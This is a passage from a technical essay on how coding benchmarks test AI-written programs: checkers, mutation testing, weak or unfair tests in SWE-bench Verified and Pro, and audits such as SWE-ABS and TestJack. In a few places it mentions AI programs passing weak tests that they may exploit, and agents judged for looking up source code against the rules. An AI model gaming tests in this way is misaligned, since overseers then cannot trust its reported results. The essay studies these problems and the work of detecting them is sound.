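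That defence works only if the agent has some reason to try the right command. An audit by Yang and colleagues found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. But *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical blog post, names two subcommands that the tests use but that are missing from the documentation given to the agent. Both belong to seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. An agent could miss them no matter how well it programs.

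None of the nine models in the May 2026 evaluation passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. But a month later, O'Connell (2026) reported that AI can reimplement entire programs without seeing the source code, based on *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark from Epoch AI.

### Properties and relations

Sometimes a test author knows a property that every correct output must have, but not which outputs are correct. Property-based testing checks such properties on many generated inputs. For a program that compresses files, one property is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original. This check works on any file, and the author doesn't need to know what the compressed version should look like.

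Property tests suit tasks with complicated outputs but simple guarantees. They miss any fault that the guarantees don't rule out. For example, a compressor that copies the file unchanged passes the round-trip check. A set of properties is usually incomplete, but for job ordering the two conditions in the checker are complete, so the property test and the checker are the same.

The weakest property commonly checked is that the program runs without an error. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) shows that programs can pass this check without printing the expected result. Form is a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. On 100 open-ended tasks, 83.0% of the programs from a specially trained model ran without an error, but on the 89 tasks where the output could be compared, only 18.0% printed the expected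 result. Chargeishvili treats 18.0% as a lower bound because many of the prompts underspecify the calculation.

Another option is to compare a program's outputs on related inputs, which testers call metamorphic testing. Shuffling the lines of a job-ordering input doesn't change which orders are valid. The program may then print a different order, but if it printed `CYCLE` before, it must do so again. Reversing every pair shouldn't change whether there is a cycle either. Relations like these are most useful when nobody knows the right output, as with a large simulation or a search engine. They can't catch a program that is wrong in a way that still satisfies them, such as one that always prints `CYCLE`.

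### Using a running service or web page

Many programs have to be tested by interacting with them. To test a web shop, for example, the harness has to start it, add an item to the basket and check whether the total changes. Some contest problems also need interaction, on a smaller scale. For these, *AutoCode* (2025) describes an "interactor", a program that exchanges several messages with the contestant's program before giving a verdict.

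A fixed script calls a specific address or presses a specific button, so the prompt must specify those names. A browser agent, a model that looks at the page and operates it, can find the button by itself. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test 32 web applications, each built by a coding agent over ten successive requests. Every request after the first has five short tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats an earlier test. The requests specify the expected behaviour but never the files, components or layout. They also include any example data the tests need, so that a test of one feature doesn't fail because the browser agent couldn't use another feature to set up the data.

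This kind of test leaves the builder the most freedom and comes closest to what a user experiences. But it is slow and covers only what appears on the screen, and the browser agent can misread the page or give up too early.

Some faults leave no trace in the output. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that receive a malicious file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one rejects the path while the other tries to open the file and fails. DualGauge has a language model tell them apart by reading a record of which parts of each program ran. The test specifies only what the attack must not achieve, so a program may reject the path, clean it up or hand it to a safe library.

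### All the tests, or a share of them

With hundreds of tests per task, the harness can require a program to pass all of them or give credit for the share passed. SWE-bench and *ProgramBench* require all of them for their main score. This is a sensible rule, because a job-ordering program that just prints the names as they appear might pass most of the tests if the input lines happen to be in a valid order already. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and they use the share passed only to compare models, since all nine scored zero under the strict rule.

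Even for strong models, the share of test plans passed can be much higher than the share of builds that fully work. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had models build 17 web products over 241 feature requests, and a browser agent then worked through 544 test plans. The three best models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. With an average of 32 plans per product, a model that failed 2% of plans at random would complete only about 52% of its builds, so the failures probably cluster in some of the builds. The share of fully working builds is more relevant to a user who needs the whole product.

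When a program must pass every test, a single unfair test can fail a correct program. If one test in a thousand is unfair, a suite of 770 has a 54% chance of containing at least one unfair test. According to Harbor, a platform that hosts a version of ProgramBench, even the original programs average below 100% on the tests, partly because some tests give unreliable results. A perfect copy could therefore fail some tasks.

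Partial credit is less sensitive to bad tests, but it depends on how many tests each behaviour has. If 300 of 770 tests exercise the help text in slightly different ways, the help text is worth 39% of the score. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks in the same format, is meant to remove this distortion. Five models write the tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and a later stage removes tests that repeat one another. Other checks look for leaked source code and unfair tests, and people make the final decisions. Vetto cares about the share of tests passed partly because the tasks are also meant for training, and a model that never passes every test would get no signal from all-or-nothing scoring.

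*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests weighting the tests by importance, which is sensible but requires someone to choose the weights. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NL2Repo-Pro* that a verdict on the whole task misses partial work, while a test pass rate can overstate it. They specify each of their 150 software libraries feature by feature. A benchmark built this way could count a feature as working only if it passes all its tests, then report the share of features that work, so that ten tests of the same feature count once.

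Any cut-off between the two extremes, such as 95%, is arbitrary. Nukrai and colleagues avoid choosing one by averaging over all of them. They imagine a user who continues with an application only as long as every request so far has scored at least $t$. $Q(t)$ is the average score over all requests, with zero for those the user never reaches, and the final grade is

$$\text{Grade} = \int_0^1 Q(t)\,dt$$

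Suppose an application has two requests, which score 0.6 and 1.0 in that order. A user with $t$ at or below 0.6 sees both, so $Q(t)$ is 0.8. A stricter user leaves after the first, so $Q(t)$ is 0.3. The grade is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$, lower than the plain average of 0.8 because an early failure lowers the grade more than a late one. The formula gives every level of patience equal weight, which is a guess about how patience varies among users.

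Most benchmarks should probably lead with the strict score and print the share of tests passed next to it. A large gap between the two is a reason to read the failing tests, because either the programs are nearly right or a few tests are wrong.

### Judging without a reference

Suppose there is no reference solution and nobody has written a checker. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, start from the observation that if two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs, $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$, disagree on a random input $X$. Its error is the probability that one program disagrees with the correct function $f^*$:

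$$I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big), \qquad E = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big), \qquad I \leq 2E$$

The inequality holds because $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, and each is wrong with probability $E$. If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the error must be at least 10%. Measuring $I$ requires no knowledge of $f^*$.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They had each model write ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. They found incoherence in 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors, and in 69% of such tasks in MBPP. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92. The detection rate for GPT-4o's errors was 33–40% with two programs per task and about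 82% with 50.

The method can't detect mistakes that a model makes every time. If all ten programs interpret "A B" as "B comes first", they agree but are all wrong. On MBPP tasks with no disagreement, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. The rankings also covered models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, which are easier to rank than a few models of similar ability. Raising the randomness setting increased the detection rate, so a comparison has to use the same setting for every model.

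A more basic limit is that the inequality assumes each task has exactly one correct function. If job-ordering programs each pick one of the six valid orders for `a b` and `c d` at random, two of them will disagree 5/6 of the time. The inequality would then put the error at 42% or more, although every program is correct. For tasks like this, disagreement is a reason to check the programs, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

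Another substitute for a reference is a language model that grades the work with a rubric, a list of specific requirements. For 32 complex tasks in the Form language, Chargeishvili gave the grading model two to six checkable requirements per task and a sheet of facts about Form. In a test, the model passed all 32 reference solutions. This shows that it accepts good work, but testing whether it rejects bad work would require a set of subtly wrong programs.

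Comparison with human graders is more informative. *EvoWeb* uses a grading procedure from an earlier benchmark, WebGen-Bench, in which a browser agent marks each expected result yes, partial or no. According to Nukrai and colleagues, that benchmark reported 86–94% agreement with people. They run the procedure with a stronger model, so the figure is only a guide to their own results. That level of agreement may be too low for an all-or-nothing score, which requires a product to pass every test plan. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of working features, a perfect product with 32 test plans would pass only about 19% of the time. Catasta therefore had to validate the grading procedure for *ViBench 2.0* specifically for the all-or-nothing score.

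Agreement also depends on how clear the question is. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access and asked nine model judges whether each agent had broken the rules by looking up source code. For the three stronger models tested, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks. Much of the disagreement was over whether reading the code of a library that the original program used should count as breaking the rules. A clearer rule might settle that, but adding more judges wouldn't. A checker is the better choice for any requirement it can decide, because it gives the same verdict every time and anyone can read the reason for it.

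### Checks that copy the reference

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents write the checks themselves. Each of its 291 tasks, drawn from 13 real Python projects, gives the agent one requirement in plain language, the project and a working implementation. The agent writes both the checks and the situations in which to run them. The benchmark then runs the checks on three kinds of code: the original, a version that breaks the requirement, and at least one version that differs from the original but still satisfies the requirement. Checks count as faithful if they reject the broken version and accept all the others.

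| Agent | Caught the broken version | Rejected a valid version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues kept only broken versions that passed the project's own tests, so ordinary bugs would probably be easier to catch. The study's design is less likely to account for the rejections of valid code. Models had made and vetted the alternative versions, but two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks and confirmed the models' decisions on 98% of them.

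The agents missed faults mostly because of their checks, and less because of the situations they chose to test. When Zhong and colleagues replaced an agent's situations with ones known to expose the fault, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed roughly three quarters of the faults they had missed before, while GPT-5.6-sol caught about two thirds of those it had missed.

A second experiment suggests why valid code failed. On 100 of the tasks, the agents received the broken version as their example instead of the correct one. They were told to follow the written requirement, but the share of faithful checks still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Their checks now rejected the correct original on 12–41% of the tasks, up from 0–15%. When their checks rejected the example, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro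 usually treated the example as wrong, but their checks also tested for things that weren't in the requirement.

An agent that writes a job-ordering checker next to a reference solution could make the same mistake. If the reference happens to print unconnected jobs alphabetically, the agent may write a checker that requires alphabetical order. The reference would pass, so testing the checker on it alone wouldn't expose the error. The checker's author should also run it on correct programs that use different methods, and on copies of those programs with a deliberate error.

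## Tests that let wrong programs pass

Even a correct checker can pass a wrong program, because it judges only the outputs for the inputs in the test suite. Suppose the job-ordering task has a correct checker but only one test input, `a b` followed by `b c`. Two wrong programs would pass, one that prints the jobs in order of first appearance and one that sorts them alphabetically. If both detect cycles correctly, a test for `CYCLE` won't expose them either.

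| Input lines | Valid order | First-appearance program | Alphabetical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b`, `b c` | a b c | a b c (passes) | a b c (passes) |
| `b c`, `a b` | a b c | b c a (fails) | a b c (passes) |
| `b a` | b a | b a (passes) | a b (fails) |

Swapping the two lines exposes only the first-appearance program, and the input `b a` exposes only the alphabetical one. The suite needs both inputs, or a single input that exposes both programs, such as `b a` followed by `c b`. The only valid order for that input is c, b, a, which neither program prints.

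### Why passing isn't proof

More tests can expose more wrong programs, but no finite number can show that a program is right for every permitted input; showing that takes a mathematical proof. With one-letter job names there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible inputs of ten lines, and the prompt allows longer names and up to 100,000 lines. Whatever inputs the tester picks, a program could store the right outputs for those inputs and print nonsense for the rest. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore call a program "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" only if it meets the requirement on all intended inputs.

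Tests can at least limit how often a program is likely to be wrong. If it fails on a share $p$ of randomly generated inputs, it passes $n$ of them in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 0.3% and $n$ = 1,000, this is about 5%. After 1,000 passes, a tester can be fairly confident that the program fails on less than 0.3% of inputs like these. As a rule of thumb, the limit after $n$ passes is $3/n$. It doesn't apply to other kinds of inputs. If the generator names jobs so that earlier ones always come first in the alphabet, the alphabetical program will pass every generated test.

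### Code coverage

The simplest way to look for gaps is to record which parts of a program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test executes. Branch coverage also looks at whether each condition has come out both true and false. Here is a reference solution for job ordering:

```
for each job, count the jobs that must come before it
ready = all jobs whose count is 0
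while ready is not empty:
    move one job from ready to the end of order
    for each job that must come after it:
        lower that job's count by 1
        if the count is now 0, add that job to ready
if order has fewer jobs than the input, print CYCLE
otherwise print order
```

Two inputs are enough to run every line and make every condition both true and false. One is `a b`, `a c`, `b c`, and the other is the cycle `a b`, `b a`. The two wrong programs pass both. Low coverage is a clear warning that some of the code is untested, but full coverage doesn't show that the tests would detect a mistake.

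### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests notice mistakes. The tester plants a small fault in the reference solution, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, and runs the tests on the faulty copy, which testers call a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. After many such faults, the tester can calculate

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

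Suppose one mutant of the job-ordering solution prints `CYCLE` only when `order` is empty. It passes both inputs above because the cycle there leaves no job that can run first. The tests lack an input such as `a b`, `b c`, `c b`, where job a can run but b and c wait for each other. The mutant prints only `a`, so this input kills it.

An equivalent mutant is still correct. If the original takes the first job from `ready` and the mutant takes the last, the mutant may print a different order, but the order is always valid, so a test that kills the mutant is too strict. No program can recognise equivalent mutants in every case, so a person or a model has to judge the mutants that survive the tests.

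The first-appearance and alphabetical programs still pass with the third input. They use different methods from the reference, so they don't resemble versions of it with small faults.

### Generated inputs

A tester can also produce inputs in bulk and compare each program's output with the reference solution's. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did this for HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then repeatedly altered these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than ten to 764.

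With more tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. An open model, Phind-CodeLlama, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1% and so overtook ChatGPT. The original tests had missed an error in ChatGPT's program for returning the items that two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted the items and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. Some sets, such as 2 and 3, come out sorted anyway, so the program passed until an input contained 6, 8 and 1.

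Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were faulty. One was meant to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. They rewrote the reference solutions before using them as the oracle.

They then looked for a much smaller suite that would work nearly as well, which makes it possible to compare ways of choosing tests:

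| Tests added to the original ones | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 10 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Enough to match the full suite's branch coverage | about 11 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Enough to kill the same mutants as the full suite | about 11 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| All generated tests | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

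For GPT-4, the tests chosen for coverage produce a fifth of the total drop, the tests chosen to catch mutants produce a little under half, and the tests chosen to catch other models' mistakes produce four fifths. Liu and colleagues left out each model's own programs when choosing its tests, so the result means that different models tend to make the same mistakes. A benchmark's author can therefore catch many errors with a few tests by first collecting wrong programs and then choosing tests that those programs fail.

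### Weak tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench's tests come from pull requests, and developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every incorrect one. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also point out that the harness runs only the test files that the pull request changed. They took all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran the rest of each project's tests as well. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Running the remaining tests is the easiest improvement available, since they already exist.

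*UTBoost* found a fault in the harness itself. The harness identifies passing tests by searching the log for their names, and it misparsed entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task it recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Such errors affected more than half of the tasks in both Verified and Lite, a 300-task subset. Correcting them showed that 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified had passed by mistake.

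The same work used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran each on the developers' patch and on patches that had passed. It found 36 tasks with weak tests. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve when data are missing. The original test had missing values in both the x and y columns. A patch that removed them from each column separately passed, but it stopped with an error when only x had a missing value, because the columns then had different lengths. After the log reading was corrected and the new tests were added, 345 patches that had passed no longer did.

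In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues searched for differences in behaviour with a tool called PatchDiff, in which a language model sees the developers' patch and the agent's patch and tries to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A patch can behave differently from the developers' and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for an issue in the mathematics library SymPy, which in a certain mode rejected ordinary points for having "imaginary coordinates". The agent had switched the check off in that mode, so points that did have imaginary coordinates were also accepted.

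From these figures, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. The 11% figure is closer to a minimum, because it counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

### Tests aimed at plausible mistakes

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, produced the wrong solutions on purpose. Their method has five steps:

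1. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, reads the issue, the developers' patch and the original tests, and writes more tests.
2. An analysis tool finds the lines near the patch that affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model adds tests for any that no test runs yet.
3. The model writes variants of the developers' patch that still pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle fault.
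4. Three models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it behaves just like the developers' patch.
5. If a faulty variant passes the new suite, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent variant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Running tests on wrong AI-written patches is mutation testing with realistic faults. In one Django task, the agent's code had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert the password to text, so they would crash if it were a number. They passed the original test because its password was "secret", which is already text.

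Yu and colleagues ran their tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), spread across half of the 500 tasks, and the average score fell by 14.6 points. Coverage again contributed the least to the drop. The first batch of tests lowered the score by 10.3 points, the tests added for coverage lowered it by another 1.0, and the faulty variants by another 3.3.

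All 30 submissions changed rank, but many scores were so close that a tiny correction could reorder them. On the same patches, the tests from *UTBoost* lowered the average by only 0.7 points and still changed the rank of 24 submissions. The uneven losses are better evidence that weak tests distort comparisons. The leading submission lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth place, while the runner-up lost 12.0 and moved up to first.

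### Auditing each passing program

All the tests in *SWE-ABS* are written before anyone looks at a submission, so they catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated. *TestJack*, from October 2026, starts from the submission. An agent running GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. It then looks for signs of faults in the submitted code, such as branches that no test runs or values that match the tests suspiciously well. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution. A second agent checks the test against the prompt and discards it if the prompt doesn't require the behaviour. Anyone can rerun the remaining tests and see the submission fail.

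The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%). Across all attempts, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share of passing attempts rejected was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. DeepSWE's prompts describe large new features with many stated requirements, which probably gives a program more ways to fall short than a brief bug report does.

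For SWE-bench Verified, the different checks give quite different answers:

| Tests used | Passing patches checked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 7.8% |
| Model-written tests (*UTBoost*) | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| Tests aimed at faulty variants (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| A separate audit of each patch (*TestJack*) | 805 | 7.6% |

Only the two middle rows use the same patches. The last row covers a single newer model, GPT-5.6, which may make fewer mistakes, and the audit has a stricter rule about what counts as a mistake. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages without their denominators. For example, *UTBoost* reports that 15.7% of passing Verified patches were wrong, but that percentage covers only the 584 patches for the 26 tasks where it had already found weak tests.

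Auditing every attempt costs very roughly $9 per attempt on the three benchmarks for which *TestJack* gives costs. A cheaper version audits a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72% of the faulty attempts for 15% of the cost. But it rejected 64% of all passing attempts, and the full audit rejected only 49% of those same attempts. Picking attempts at random would have done nearly as well, with a 43% match, because the full audit rejected 43% of all passing attempts on these benchmarks. For attempts rejected by the tests from *SWE-ABS*, the match was 50%. *TestJack* attributes the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts, though the full audit may also miss many faults. Either way, the methods all show that weak tests are common, but they differ on which programs are wrong, so the 34.4% should be treated with caution.

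### When an added test asks for too much

Adding tests can never raise a score if the programs stay the same and each must pass every test. Wu and colleagues note that whether the newly rejected programs are faulty depends on the added tests. According to Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a patch that fails proves nothing by itself, since the test may be too strict.

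The Django password example shows how hard it is to tell a wrong program from an unfair test. The developers' patch converts the password to text, so a numeric password works. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numbers. A reviewer could reasonably call the missing conversion a bug, or call the test unfair because a password is text.

The methods protect against unfair tests in different ways. EvalPlus adds explicit input rules to 83 HumanEval problems, such as "n must be greater than 0", and discards generated inputs that break them. This rules out meaningless inputs, but for valid inputs the reference solution's output still counts as the only right answer. In *UTBoost*, two of the researchers reviewed every disagreement between patches, and Wang and colleagues kept a category for cases they couldn't decide. Human review is slow, but these disagreements need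 it. Wu and colleagues cite an older study of Java repairs in which 16 repairs previously labelled correct failed generated tests. Ten of the labels were wrong, and the other six failures were false alarms.

Yu and colleagues had a model remove details specific to the developers' patch, such as exact error messages, from the tests, and used the equivalent variants to find tests that were still too strict. They then inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found that 53 still had tests tied to the developers' patch, and corrected or removed those tests. Leaving out the new tests for those 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, which is 15% of the passing patches. The main finding still holds, but about a quarter of the rejections depend on those corrections.

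*TestJack* bases its tests on the prompt and uses the reference solution only to confirm that each test can be passed. If the prompt only implies a requirement and most models skip it, *TestJack* attributes the failure to the prompt and doesn't reject the program for it. This rule is sensible, but it can let through a mistake that most models share. The method also can't test a requirement that the reference solution doesn't meet, because the reference would fail the test.

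A more direct safeguard is to keep a collection of correct programs that use different methods, and to accept a new test only if all of them pass it. Whoever wrote the job-ordering task could write three or four such programs in an afternoon. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both how many faulty programs a stronger suite catches and how many valid alternatives it still accepts.

### Signs of a weak suite

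A benchmark's user can often spot weak tests without repeating these audits, starting by comparing the requirements with what the tests check. One SWE-bench Pro task is to make the music server Navidrome keep track of album artwork, which includes adding a column to its database. The only graded test checks that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg` and a few other details. *TestJack* describes a program by GPT-5.6 that passed without creating the column. The test ran 6.7% of the lines the model had added. The program failed the project's existing database tests, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

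Test inputs that are all alike, such as passwords that are always text, are another warning sign. In a task from the website Open Library, a function must report how many notes it could not move. The official test has only one such note, so a program that always reports 1 passes, whether or not the model meant to exploit the test.

Users can also test a suite by running it on programs they know are wrong. If the unchanged project passes every test, or an alphabetical sorter passes a job-ordering suite, the suite needs improvement. If passing programs give different outputs on new inputs, the suite may have missed a fault. Users can also check the log for tests that the harness skipped or misread, since those tests can't catch faults.

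Low scores on a benchmark don't show that its tests are good, because a task can be hard to solve and still have tests that miss most mistakes. When Yu and colleagues collected their data, the best submission to SWE-bench Pro solved 45.9% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. But their stronger tests lowered the average score on a sample of 150 Pro tasks by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

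To estimate how many passing programs are wrong, someone has to read a random sample of them. If 5 out of 50 are wrong, the share of wrong programs among all that passed is probably between 3% and 22%. The sample has to come from all passing programs, since a sample of suspicious ones would make the benchmark look worse than it is.

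## Tests that fail correct programs

Tests can also fail a program that does everything the prompt asks. One SWE-bench Verified task, django-16667, concerns a form field in the web framework Django that takes a date as a separate year, month and day. According to the issue, Django crashes if someone submits an extremely large number for one of these. After the developers' fix, the field returns the text "0-0-0" for such a date, and the hidden test requires exactly that text, though the issue doesn't specify what to return. Aggarwal and Hu point out that for other invalid dates, the field already returns whatever the user submitted. An agent that extends this behaviour to very large numbers stops the crash but fails the task.

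The test makes sense in its original setting. Developers usually add a test along with a fix so that they notice if a later change alters what the fixed code does, and checking for an exact value is useful for that. SWE-bench uses the same test to judge models that have never seen the fix, which turns the developers' incidental choices into requirements.

A test can also fail a correct program by requiring an exact message. OpenAI gives the example of scikit-learn-14520, in which a user of a machine-learning library notices that a function ignores its `copy` option and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires a warning that the option will be removed, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing their pull request.

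OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two more cases. In pylint-4551, the task is to make a diagram tool show type hints. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to add. If the agent's code has no function with that name, the file stops with an error before any tests run. In sympy-18199, the developers' pull request fixed three problems in one function, and the tests check all three, but the prompt describes only one.

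It is often a matter of taste whether to call the test overly strict or the prompt underspecified. The Django test would be fair if "0-0-0" were either added to the issue or removed from the test.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 counted as severe. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so one severe rating was enough to exclude a task.

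The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might be unfair. These and other problems removed 68.3% of the sample. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500. Because one objection was enough to flag a task, the 61.1% probably overstates how many tasks were unfair, and OpenAI calls the filter "likely to be overzealous".

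GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks were impossible.

### What OpenAI found in 2026

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

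The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the prompt didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to a selected set of hard tasks. Unfair tests make a task harder, so selecting tasks that a strong model often fails produces a set with a higher share of unfair ones than the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks in the set were faulty, which would be 16.4% of the benchmark if the other 362 tasks were all sound.

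Claude Mythos 5 later passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Its score of 95.5% leaves no more than 23 tasks unsolved. It may have guessed or inferred what the tests required, or known the developers' fixes from its training data, since OpenAI found signs of contamination in every model it checked. Either way, passing such a task depends partly on reproducing the developers' choices.

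OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of the interface for each task, partly to supply the names and details that an issue alone leaves out. In eight months, the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

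In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro as well. An automated filter read the prompts, tests and model attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways:

- Investigator agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a point that looks ambiguous in the prompt. A researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
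- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. In one broken task, the prompt's examples of a formatted table of contents begin with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that copies the examples exactly fails.

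"Broken" also covers tasks whose tests are too weak. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share that can fail a correct program is 24.7% according to the engineers and 23.3% according to the agent-assisted review, so the two reviews differ mostly on weak tests. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks selected by the filter, so they would have missed any fault that the filter missed.

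### Independent audits and the makers' repair

According to Aggarwal and Hu, a project called *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* collected complaints about 119 of the 731 public tasks and revised 102 of those tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Since the project started from complaints, its counts are a minimum. They also cite *PAIChecker*, which found that the pull request didn't match the issue in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

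Scale AI, which makes SWE-bench Pro, published a repaired version with Reflection AI in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. That is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the largest group of changes, 247 tasks, concerned the grading software or the environment. Some of those faults could also fail correct programs. In 16 of the discarded tasks, for example, the list of required tests named a whole file, so an unrelated failure anywhere in the file counted against the agent.

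The faults OpenAI was mainly looking for fall into two smaller groups. The tests required something unstated in 141 tasks and contradicted the prompt in another 15. Together these tasks make up 21.3% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's 23–25%, although the two teams defined their categories differently.

To find the faults, the team first had a model compare each prompt with its tests and reference solution. The team then ran four combinations of agent and model on every task and had another model read the failures. This second method flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed. One of the 54 is from vuls, a security scanner, and asks for code that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the code has to use something else. Two of the four combinations wrote code that reported the folder name, `Sample.app`, as the prompt seemed to ask, but the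 test required `Sample`. Running capable agents exposed this missing rule without anyone having to suspect it in advance.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

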